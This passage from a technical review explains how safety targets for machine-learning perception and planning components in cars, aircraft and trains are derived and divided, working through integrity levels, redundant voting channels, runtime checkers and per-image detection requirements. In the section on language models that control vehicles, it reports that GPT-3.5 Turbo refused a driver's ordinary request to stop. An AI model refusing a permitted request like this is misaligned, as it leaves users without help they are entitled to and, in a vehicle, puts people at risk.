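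deaths per hour = share of time × failures per hour × P(collision if it fails) × P(death if they collide)

The framework gives no numbers for this case. Suppose the car spends 10% of its time with another vehicle alongside, half of the wrong lane changes made at those times cause a collision, and 2% of those collisions are fatal. A budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour would allow one wrong lane change in a million hours of driving in that situation. If the planned sensors cannot meet this limit, the engineers advise against the function, and the company removes it from the product before anyone trains a model.

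According to the framework, changing the product usually reduces risk more than any other measure, but under positive risk balance it can make the criterion stricter. If the company excludes driving in rain, the fair comparison is with human drivers on dry roads, who may have fewer accidents. The team then has to recalculate the human rate and every budget that depends on it.

### Why an integrity level gives no recall target

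BMW's example rates the blocked-lane scenario S3 for severity, E2 for exposure and C3 for controllability. The ISO 26262 table, which Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, gives the same result as adding the three digits. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum gets no integrity level, only ordinary quality management (QM). The blocked-lane scenario adds up to 8, so the requirement to avoid the collision is ASIL B.

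ASIL B determines which methods the developers should use for specifying, coding and testing, but not what share of stopped vehicles the detector must find, because the rating does not depend on the budget. If BMW cut the budget to a tenth, the system could fail in at most one encounter in 20 million, and the scenario would still be ASIL B. More generally, Salem and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 states neither the acceptance criterion behind its levels nor how much each level must reduce the risk.

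The standard limits how often random hardware failures, such as a broken sensor chip, may violate a safety goal. The rate must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour at ASIL C. The figure for ASIL B is also 10⁻⁷, but only as a recommendation, and ASIL A has none. A separate metric covers hardware faults that could violate a safety goal on their own. The hardware must avoid or control at least 99% of them at ASIL D, 97% at C and 90% at B, weighted by how often the faults occur. The 90% figure measures protection against broken parts, so it is not a recall target for object detection.

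Applying the hourly hardware limit to a detector would also be a mistake. If missed vehicles caused 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour in the blocked-lane scenario, and one in ten were fatal, they would cause 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. The rate from this one scenario would equal the entire human rate in BMW's example and be ten times the scenario's own budget.

A feature without any integrity level, such as the hands-off driving that Abbaspour and colleagues analyse, can still need a target under ISO 21448. Their remedy is to require diverse sensing methods to keep the car within its operational design domain. They make a good case that developers of such features need a numerical target, but they do not derive one or state the criterion, the estimated risk or how reliable the sensing must be.

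### Levels tied to probabilities in industry

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 descends, links its safety integrity levels (SIL) to ranges of probabilities. It defines integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions satisfactorily (quoted in Salem and colleagues). BMW's framework reproduces the ranges.

| Level | Failures per demand, if demands are rare | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent or continuous |
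|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A demand is one occasion on which the safety function has to act. An emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant might have to act once every few years, so it belongs in the middle column. IEC 61508 classes demands as frequent if they occur more than once a year, so a car that meets a blocked lane every 50 hours of driving belongs in the right-hand column. The tolerable rate is 0.02 demands per hour × 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per demand, or 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. This puts the scenario at the top of the industrial scale, although it is second from the bottom of the automotive one.

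The comparison is rough because the two standards define their levels differently, but it shows how little one can infer from an ASIL B rating. BMW's engineers could not use their calculated probability to assign the ASIL, because ISO 26262 requires them to sort the estimates into its classes and read the level from the table. A team that wants compliance and a performance target therefore has to do both analyses.

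According to BMW's framework, no method of measuring conventional software against such rates is broadly accepted. Even under IEC 61508, engineers therefore use the tolerable rate to choose a safety integrity level, then use that level to choose development methods. For a learned detector, they can also use the rate as a target for measured errors.

### Aviation and rail

Aviation assigns both a maximum probability and a level of development rigour according to the severity of a failure's effects. For large aeroplanes, a failure with catastrophic effects may have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and equipment that could cause one on its own must meet the strictest development assurance level, DAL A. The corresponding limits are 10⁻⁷ and DAL B for hazardous effects, 10⁻⁵ and DAL C for major effects, and 10⁻³ and DAL D for minor effects.

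EASA's 2024 concept paper keeps this pairing for machine learning and adds performance metrics. Where the safety assessment needs a probability, the metrics must give a conservative estimate of how often each type of failure occurs. If a runway detector misses two runways in 1,000 test images, the best estimate is 0.2%, but a conservative estimate at 95% confidence is about 0.6%. EASA goes further than the guidelines for conventional aircraft software, which avoid failure probabilities. It admits in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more investigation.

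EASA will also at first accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no DAL A or B items. Unless a conventional system provides independent protection, this restricts learned components to functions whose failure has major effects at worst, for which the tolerable probability is around 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The restriction also makes sense statistically, because demonstrating 10⁻⁹ by testing would take 10,000 times as much evidence as demonstrating 10⁻⁵.

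For railways, Hunter and colleagues propose a method they call SACRED, prompted by plans for driverless light rail in Berlin. Their system is hypothetical and uses front-mounted cameras to detect obstacles. The method has seven steps:

1. Turn the idea into a description of where and how the train will run.
2. Identify hazards, both physical (a person on the track) and digital (how the computer represents that person).
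3. Check the hazards and the best responses to them with train drivers and incident reports.
4. Rank the hazards by how critical they are.
5. Plan what happens when the system misses a serious hazard.
6. Compare the design with available technology.
7. Write a safe operating concept that sets out the conditions in which the train may run.

Hunter and colleagues object to average performance as a measure of safety. Suppose one obstacle in 500 is a person lying on the track, and the detector misses every one of them. Its recall could still be 99.8%. BMW's separate budgets would expose this failure if someone had listed that scenario, and SACRED's interviews with drivers are a sensible way to find such cases. But SACRED produces qualitative metrics and no numerical target, and the paper introduces it without a completed case study. A railway that used it would still need an acceptance criterion,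 such as GAMAB, to decide how many misses are tolerable.

### Standards still in preparation

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) includes a short clause on deriving acceptance criteria. It is a technical report, so it describes methods without imposing requirements. Its intended successor is a three-part specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance, and Part 3 examples. Developers should use Part 1 together with existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page. Part 3 was a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

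The aviation industry's standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European counterpart, EUROCAE, is late. In August 2025, when the draft was open for public comment, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presentation gave June 2026 as the publication date. The page for *WG-114*, the EUROCAE working group responsible, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information and use cases to follow in June 2027.

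EASA is turning its AI guidance into rules. EASA (2026) says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and dates its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, to 10 November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. On 3 June 2026, EASA also published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

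## Dividing the target among the parts of the system

BMW's limit of one failure in two million encounters with a blocked lane applies to the whole car. The teams responsible for the camera's trained detector, the radar and the brakes each need their own limit. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves dividing the overall limit to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* explains why neither is enough for a self-driving car. ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they find, which nobody can do for a perception system. ISO 21448 suggests dividing the limit but is vague about how to do it.

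Driver assistance mostly avoids this problem. In the lane-keeping assistant that can steer only gently, the limit on steering force must meet a strict integrity level, but it doesn't need a camera. The driver corrects the remaining errors, so the lane detector can have a lenient target. In a Level 3 car, the detector has to share the whole target with the other parts.

### Working down from the accident

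*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) sets out a general procedure for dividing the target. A group of experts first looks for hazards by applying guide words such as "no" or "too much" to each thing the system is supposed to do. They write out the chain of events from each cause to its consequence, then join the chains into a fault tree, a diagram with the accident at the top and component failures at the bottom. Logic gates in between show whether one failure is enough to cause the next event or several must happen together.

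The gates determine how the probabilities combine. Suppose the car hits the stopped vehicle if the sensors miss it, the computer loses their message or the brakes do not respond. Any one of these failures is enough, so their small probabilities add up, and the team might allow 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the sensors and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for each of the other two. If two independent failures must happen together, their probabilities multiply, so each part can be much less reliable than the whole.

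Many divisions give the same total, so the engineers try different combinations to find a practical one, and try again if the model falls short after retraining. Only dangerous mistakes, such as classifying a red light as green, count against the model's share of the collision budget. Classifying a green light as red counts against a separate budget for needless stops.

The component's integrity level also depends on this analysis. As *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* explains, engineers choose the level by how severely the component's failure would affect the system, which they can't judge until they have settled the architecture.

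### Perception errors in dangerous situations

A missed vehicle does no harm if it is pulling away. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, use this to derive a limit on perception errors. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision. Their model is a sum of two products:

collisions per hour = misses per hour × P(situation in which a miss causes a collision) + false alarms per hour × P(situation in which a false alarm causes a collision)

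A "miss" in this model includes any error that makes the situation look safer than it is, such as overestimating the distance to the car ahead. An error counts only if it changes what the planning software decides. For example, if the true distance is below the safe minimum but the perceived distance is above it, the car fails to brake when it should.

Oboril and colleagues apply the model to following another vehicle on a German motorway. They leave out false alarms because, in their data, a false alarm would have to last more than a second to cause a severe crash. Their traffic data come from HighD, which contains 150 hours of drone recordings. They count a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking, or if the car behind is faster and would reach it within five seconds.

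| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |

The products add up to 19.9%, so about one miss in five would lead to a collision. (The text of the paper gives the total as 17.6%, which is the figure for the middle speed range, but the requirements in the paper follow from 19.9%.)

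German accident statistics imply that human drivers have one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours on the motorway. Oboril and colleagues want the automated car to be about ten times better, with a million hours between collisions. Dividing 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour by 0.199 collisions per miss gives a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, or one in 200,000 hours. The paper's introduction and conclusion give a looser limit of 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, but at that rate the car would have a collision every 500,000 hours, twice as often as the target allows.

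The limit covers misses caused by hardware failures as well as by the model. Hardware that just met the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would use 0.2% of the allowance if every failure caused a miss. That leaves nearly all of the allowance for the model's mistakes.

The multiplication is valid only if misses are as likely in dangerous situations as at other times. This is doubtful because radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) sometimes fail to separate a stationary object from its background, and a stationary vehicle in the lane ahead is one of the most dangerous things to miss. If misses were three times as likely in dangerous situations as in the rest of driving, an overall rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ would lead to a collision every 470,000 hours. The 19.9% also describes human drivers, and an automated car that keeps a longer distance would spend less time in danger, so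 it could meet the same target with a higher miss rate.

Another weakness of the model is that it ignores how long an error lasts, as Oboril and colleagues acknowledge. In a demonstration, they ran PointPillars, a lidar-based detector with about 90% recall, on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. They counted each frame as a separate error, which gives 12 errors an hour and a collision about every 25 minutes. Counting three errors instead would have given a collision every 2.3 hours. At five frames a second, a one-frame miss lasts a fifth of a second and would rarely cause a crash, but a detector that never sees the car ahead will still be missing it when that car brakes. The limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour is therefore incomplete until someone defines how long a miss must last to count as an error.

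BMW's framework avoids the assumption about dangerous situations by testing the sensors in each hazard scenario. Engineers put a stopped vehicle between two lanes on a test track and count how often each sensor fails to detect it. Testing every scenario separately takes more work, but the results already include any difficulty the scenario itself causes.

### Three sensors and a vote

One sensor cannot be relied on to meet BMW's target for the blocked lane, 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per encounter. In the framework's simplified design, a camera, a radar and a lidar each feed a separate channel with its own neural network. Each channel tracks the vehicles ahead and requests emergency braking if one is closer than the safe distance for the current speed. The car brakes if at least two of the three channels request it.

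In the framework's example, the team re-enacts the scenario 1,000 times, and the three channels miss the stopped vehicle 0, 1 and 2 times. No misses in 1,000 encounters does not prove a probability of zero, so the framework uses a cautious estimate, adding one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters. The estimates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The vote fails if at least two channels miss the same vehicle, and if the channels are independent the probability is:

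P(vote fails) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

The result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one encounter in 91,000. This is about 90 times lower than the best single channel's rate, but still 22 times the target. The team supported it with 1,000 encounters, whereas testing the complete car would have required roughly 100,000. In a later example, the framework misprints the three estimates as 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000 instead of 1,000. Using those values would give 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and lead a reader to conclude that the design meets the target.

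Engineers can solve the formula for p, the miss rate each channel would have to achieve. For three equally good channels, the formula is approximately 3p². Setting this to 5 × 10⁻⁷ gives a p of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, so each channel could miss one stopped vehicle in about 2,450.

The team could also change the voting rule. The table is based on the original test results and an illustrative assumption that each channel also requests braking in one of every 1,000 situations where it is unnecessary.

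| Channels needed for braking | Probability of missing a stopped vehicle | Probability of braking for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| Any two | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All three | 6 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

If any one channel could trigger the brakes, the existing sensors would easily meet the target for misses, but the car would brake unnecessarily 1,000 times as often as under the two-channel rule. Braking hard on a motorway is a hazard with its own safety requirement. Under the two-channel rule, an error in a single channel can neither cause braking nor prevent it.

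This arithmetic counts every late detection as a failure, even though braking late may still slow the car enough to make the crash harmless. BMW's team therefore records the distance at which each channel detects the vehicle, and uses simple failure probabilities mainly for early estimates.

### Failures that the channels share

The vote is much less effective if the channels fail together. Suppose each of three equal channels misses 4 × 10⁻⁴ of stopped vehicles, and 1% of those misses have a cause that makes all three channels miss at once. The shared misses alone have a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶, eight times the target. The system would meet the target only if each channel missed no more than about one stopped vehicle in 20,000.

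The 1% is an assumed value for what reliability engineers call the beta factor. BMW's framework mentions the beta-factor method but gives no value, because such parameters are hard to estimate from rare failures. In this example, one shared miss would occur in every 250,000 encounters.

Channels can also fail together without any single event that blinds them all. Suppose 5% of the stopped vehicles are low, empty trailers that are hard for every sensor to detect. Each channel misses one in 200 trailers and one in 6,300 other vehicles, so its average miss rate is still 4 × 10⁻⁴. For any given vehicle, the three channels fail independently. But the vote fails for about 7.5 in 100,000 trailers, which raises the overall failure probability to 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, nearly eight times the target. An engineer who knew only each channel's average would calculate 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ and wrongly conclude that the design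 meets the target.

The framework gives examples of a shared cause affecting different kinds of parts. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery, so the car has less room to stop but needs more. If the steering control fails on a slippery road, the backup plan may be to brake to a halt, but the slippery road also makes the brakes work badly.

BMW uses different types of sensor partly to reduce such dependence, and trains the channels on separately collected data. The framework also calls for checks on the training and evaluation tools, since a fault in a shared tool could put the same error into all three networks. These measures cannot remove every shared cause. Where the team suspects one, such as the type of vehicle, it can split the test results by vehicle type and estimate each channel's failures for each type. The calculation for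 the trailers works this way, but the method only covers shared causes that someone has thought of.

### Why the channels keep their integrity level

In conventional engineering, redundancy can make development cheaper. For example, ISO 26262 allows a team to implement an ASIL D requirement with two elements developed to ASIL B, which is called decomposition. BMW's three channels appear to be good candidates for decomposition because the vote prevents a software bug in one channel from controlling the brakes.

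However, the standard requires that the elements be sufficiently independent and that each meet the original safety requirement by itself. Here, that requirement is that the car must avoid a collision with the stopped vehicle. A camera channel that misses one stopped vehicle in 500 does not meet it, even when all its hardware and software work as designed. All three channels therefore have to keep the ASIL B of the original requirement.

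BMW's framework treats this as a limitation of the standard and suggests that a revision could allow a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits interact. The voting example shows why the present rule is sensible. If a bug silently disables the best channel, the vote needs both of the others, and its probability of failure rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻³, or about 450 times. The bug would make no difference if the two remaining channels were perfect, but learned channels already depend on one another to cover their ordinary misses, so they have little capacity left to cover bugs. A numerical analysis might still justify a lower level in some designs, but it would need an estimate of how often such bugs occur, and engineers have no such estimate for conventional software.

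### Networks with no separate detector

An end-to-end driving system is a neural network trained to turn sensor data directly into driving actions. It may never produce a list of the vehicles around it, in which case nobody can count missed vehicles or assign a miss rate. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of these systems, reports that the public evidence for their safety consists mostly of benchmark results, and that formal verification is much less developed.

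*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes building redundancy into the network by giving each type of sensor its own encoder, a part of the network that converts raw data into an internal representation. The network merges these representations and uses them to drive. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder should still supply enough information. Kirchner and colleagues compare this design to decomposition under ISO 26262.

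The comparison is weak because BMW combines its channels with a voting rule simple enough to check completely, while these encoders feed into a large learned network that can itself fail. The implementation that Kirchner and colleagues describe also projects the lidar data onto the camera's image and passes the combined data through one shared transformer, so the two paths join even earlier than in the concept. The paper is a short outline that gives no failure rates and leaves how to verify independence to future work.

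### Giving the target to a runtime checker

Engineers can also leave the network whole and add a second system that checks its actions while the car is driving. The network, or any other planner, proposes an action, and the checker overrides it if it looks dangerous. The target then divides into two factors:

P(system fails) = P(planner fails) × P(checker lets the failure through, given that the planner has failed)

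If the planner fails in one of every 1,000 demands, the checker must catch at least 99.95% of those failures, missing no more than one in 2,000, to meet the target of 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per demand.

According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), if the checker is sufficiently independent under IEC 61508, developers can treat the learned component as unrelated to safety and give its original integrity level to the checker. This is a big advantage when the checker is simple, like the limit on steering force. A checker that has to detect a stopped vehicle needs sensors and perception software, which also miss things, so its engineers face the same difficulty that BMW had with its channels.

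A lack of independence is also the main problem with the guard proposed in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026). The guard applies explicit traffic rules to the commands of a trained driving network and restricts them to a safe set. It raised the task success rate by 15% without retraining. But the guard gets its information about the scene from the driving network, so if the network does not register a pedestrian, the guard will not brake for that pedestrian. If one in ten of the planner's failures began with something the network did not perceive, the guard would let all of those through. With a planner that fails once in 1,000 demands, the system would then fail once in 10,000, which is 200 times the target. The guard is a useful improvement to the planner, but engineers should not count it as a separate factor.

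*Argus* (2025) describes another runtime monitor, which takes over from the driving network when it detects a hazard and later returns control. Its developers tested it on two benchmarks with three end-to-end driving systems. Testing on several systems is valuable because a monitor's success depends on the driving system it checks.

### How retraining the planner can weaken the checker

One shortcut for estimating the whole system's failure rate is to measure the checker's miss rate once and multiply it by the failure rate of each new version of the planner. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this shortcut in a driving simulator. Their planner was an end-to-end network that learned by trial and error, and they saved five versions at different stages of training. The checker used lidar and conventional software to trigger emergency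 braking. They ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the checker, then replayed the runs with it to see how many crashes it would have prevented.

The table compares two versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the checker | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the checker prevented | 75% | 60% |
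| Crashes per km with the checker | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version of the planner crashed 26% less often than the second by itself, but 18% more often with the checker. It had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the checker was good at preventing, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the checker could not stop. The combination got worse in all four traffic conditions. An engineer who assumed that the checker was as effective with the fifth version as with the second would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%, averaged over the four conditions.

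These cars crashed every few kilometres, so the percentages do not apply to a product. The checker also could not cause a crash in this set-up, because the simulation let it brake only in the last two seconds before a collision. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not that it is common, but the possibility is enough to rule out the shortcut as a safety argument.

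The same thing can happen at the much lower rates in the earlier example. In two million demands, the planner fails 2,000 times and the checker misses one of those failures. Retraining then eliminates 1,000 failures that the checker would have caught. The checker still misses one, so the car is no safer, even though multiplying the new failure rate by the old miss rate gives half the earlier risk. The team has to measure the planner and checker together after every change to the planner.

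A more robust way to divide the target is to give the planner no credit. In BMW's example, a separate comfort channel does the ordinary driving, and the three-channel vote has to meet the full 5 × 10⁻⁷ by itself. The comfort channel and the vote can't both fail more often than the vote fails, however correlated their failures are. This allocation makes the requirement on the checker far stricter, since it must miss at most one in two million encounters instead of one in 2,000 planner failures. It also still depends a little on the planner, because a new version that approached stopped vehicles faster would make the encounters harder than those in which the team measured the vote.

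*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists other reasons why an argument based on a monitor can fail. The monitor can become outdated when the sensors adapt or degrade, or when the surroundings change. The design may also rely on a person to take over when the monitor fails, even though no one has analysed whether that person can.

### Dividing by instruction and scenario

Some new driving systems also take spoken or written instructions. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a single network that takes in camera images and text and produces driving actions, often with an explanation in words. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) build a safety argument for one such model, SimLingo, which drives in a simulator.

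Yu and colleagues mostly divide the target by what the car is asked to do, rather than by component. Two of their main claims are that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. They then split each claim by driving situation, drawing on a list of nine that includes crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing. To support the second claim, they add "safe events" to the usual hazard analysis, which covers only what can go wrong. These events describe what should happen when the car follows a reasonable instruction.

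This structure suits a network that engineers cannot divide into parts, because they can test each claim from outside. It contains no numerical targets, but BMW's formula could supply them. Suppose that once in every 1,000 hours, passengers tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. Suppose also that the car hits the person half the time when it obeys, and that one such collision in 100 is fatal. A budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour would then allow the car to obey one such instruction in 5,000. The real frequencies are unknown, and Yu and colleagues' argument applies only to the simulator, where pedestrians move at random.

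### Delay and refusal in language models

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines Talk2Drive, an open-source project that uses a general-purpose language model to control a car. One program transcribes the driver's speech, the language model interprets it, and the system turns the model's answer into a command for the vehicle. Feakins and colleagues divide the hazard of delayed steering between two causes, a model response that is too slow and model behaviour that does not match human values or intentions. ISO/PAS 8800 calls the second a value alignment problem and covers it in a few short sections.

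They spoke 30 commands to the system with each of four models. The last column converts the longest delay into distance at 50 km/h.

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance travelled in the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105 s | 1.5 km |

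Engineers can divide a time limit among components much as they divide a probability, but delays in a sequence add up. In the pedestrian example, the car had one second between detection and full braking. Transcribing the speech took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average, so the system would have exceeded that limit even with an instant language model. The longest delay matters more than the average, because a car that usually responds in two seconds can still hit someone when it takes five. All four models are now out of date, and a smaller model running in the car might be much faster. In any case, a sensible design would keep emergency braking separate from spoken commands.

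Value alignment is harder to express as a target. When the driver said "Stop here please", three of the four models stopped, but GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. AI companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but a refusal that might be harmless in a chat window left the car moving. A carmaker that buys access to such a model did not choose its training data and may not be able to correct the behaviour at its source. ISO/PAS 8800 suggests measures such as adversarial testing and written instructions to the model about its values. Feakins and colleagues judge that these measures have had little testing in vehicles, and both branches of their safety argument remain incomplete.

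Feakins and colleagues say their experiment shows that these failures can happen and does not estimate how often. Thirty commands are too few for that. Even if a model had handled all 30 correctly, BMW's cautious formula would put its probability of failure at one in 32. There is also no agreed set of right answers yet. They compared the models with a simple keyword rule and found agreement of between 57% and 70%, but the rule mapped "Please speed up" to a change to the left lane. Before anyone can give a language model a share of the target, they have to decide what counts as a failure.

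## Turning a component target into requirements on the model

A limit such as one failure per 2,000 demands applies to a component that watches the scene for a second or more before it decides. The people who train the model inside that component work with single labelled images, so they need a limit on errors per image. Pai derives one for a system that warns aircraft crews of no-entry signs. The limit depends heavily on whether the model's errors on successive images are independent.

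### A warning for no-entry signs

An aircraft system uses a forward-facing camera to detect no-entry signs during taxiing and warns the crew when it confirms one. Pilots should see the signs themselves, so a missing warning has only minor effects, and aviation tolerates one such failure in 1,000 flight hours. Pai takes the system and its failure budgets from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The fault tree in that paper allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight for missed signs. With an average of two signs per flight, that leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. Pai states the limit per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft meets one sign before take-off and one after landing.

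The component has 12 images in which to find each sign. At 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and 20 more while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The camera has to detect signs from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres for detection. The aircraft covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, and the camera takes 12 images in that time at about ten a second.

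The model either finds the sign in an image (a hit) or misses it. Ordinary code then confirms the sign if at least six of the 12 images are hits, in any order. The component therefore fails if the model misses the sign in seven or more.

### From one sign in 5,000 to one image in ten

If every image has the same probability p of a miss, and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of seven or more:

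P(component fails) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. There are 792 ways to choose seven, so if p is 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The other five terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ limit. The total rises steeply with p and reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. A model that misses the sign in one image in ten therefore meets the component's limit of one missed sign in 5,000.

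Pai writes requirements for each level:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Component | Fails to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations |
| Confirmation code | Confirms a sign if at least 6 of 12 images are hits, and rejects it if at least 7 are misses |
| Model, per image | Misses the sign with a probability of at most 0.1 |
| Model, on test data | Has a miss rate of at most 0.1, and so a recall of at least 0.9 |
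| Model, over all the inputs it may meet | Has an error rate of at most 0.124 |

The difference between 0.1 and 0.124 is a margin, in case the model does worse in use than in the test.

A further requirement, which limits the "tolerable miss ratio" to 0.187, is harder to interpret. The figure is the average share of misses in a set of 12 images plus one standard deviation. If the limit applies to each set, it allows only two misses, and a model that misses 10% of images independently would exceed it for one sign in nine. If it applies to the long-run average, it is looser than the 10% limit, and a model that just met it would fail to confirm 2.6 signs in 1,000, which is 13 times the component's limit. The figure might work as a warning level, but it does not follow from the safety target as the other requirements do.

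The number of hits needed for confirmation is also a choice. By the same formula, requiring five hits in 12 would allow a miss rate of about 17%, and requiring seven would allow about 8%. Dmitriev and colleagues chose five hits and a miss rate of up to 19%, using a Poisson distribution, which is less exact here than the binomial. Under the binomial formula, their combination has a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

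### Signs that are hard in every image

Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light from nearly the same place, so the model, like the stop-sign detector, may miss a faded sign in all of them. The table shows four detectors that each miss the sign in exactly 10% of images, so all four meet the recall requirement.

| Pattern of misses | Signs the component fails to confirm | Compared with the limit |
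|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 in 100,000 | One quarter |
| 1% of signs are hard, with a miss rate of 90%; the rest have about 9.2% | 1 in 100 | 50 times |
| All 12 images of a sign fail together | 1 in 10 | 500 times |
| Either seven images of a sign fail or none do | 17 in 100 | 860 times |

In the second row, the component confirms almost none of the hard signs, and the other 99% of signs account for almost none of the failures. With an average miss rate of 10%, the component would meet its limit only if hard signs made up less than about one in 6,700 of all signs. The last row is the worst possible case because each failure involves only the minimum number of misses needed to cause it. To guarantee that the component meets its limit whatever the pattern of misses, the model could miss the sign in no more than about one image in 8,600.

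How independent a detector's errors are depends on their cause. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report on neural networks in aircraft written with the company Daedalean, distinguishes isolated glitches from weak regions. A glitch may disappear when a single pixel changes, so an error on one image does not make an error on the next more likely. In weak regions, where training data is thin or the task is harder, errors come in runs. EASA therefore wants developers to examine average errors over subsets of the operating conditions, since a good overall average can hide a weak region.

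*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) shows how much assuming that misses are independent can affect the software that receives the detections. In its example, a lidar detector stops detecting a car that is still there, probably because the car is far away and its black surfaces absorb the laser light. A tracker that assumes each miss has an independent 5% chance soon calculates an 11% probability that the car exists, while a tracker that allows for persistent misses calculates 87.5%.

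More recent evidence is indirect. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the internal activity of a car's object detector to flag frames where the detector has missed an object. The monitor predicts misses in the next frame as accurately as in the current one, and only modestly less accurately 1.5 seconds ahead, which is longer than the whole 12-image window. It could not do this if all misses were unrelated glitches. However, the data do not identify which object the detector missed, so the monitor may partly be recognising busy scenes in which the detector misses a different object each time.

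### Specifying with one assumption and testing without it

Pai accepts that the images are correlated and that the binomial model's assumption does not hold, but replies that the model is for specifying the requirements and must not be used to verify them. The team has to test the component on correlated sequences against all the requirements, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. A team that follows the whole procedure would therefore reject a detector that could not detect 1% of signs, provided the test sequences include hard signs in realistic proportions.

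Even with this reply, the per-image requirement is not sufficient. Pai argues that random errors lie between the ideal case, in which the model is always right, and the worst case, in which it is always wrong, so requirements derived from random errors meet the limit by construction. But the detector with 1% hard signs also lies between those extremes. It has exactly the required recall of 90% and still exceeds the component's limit by a factor of 50, which only the test of the component itself would reveal.

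That test also needs much more data. A few thousand independent images are enough to measure a miss rate near 10% to within a percentage point, although Pai's more cautious sample-size calculation gives a larger number. Showing with 95% confidence that the component misses no more than one sign in 5,000 takes about 15,000 separate encounters without a failure, and the 12 images from one encounter count as one sample. The derivation was appealing because it replaced a very small probability with one that is easy to measure, but this test requires measuring a very small probability again.

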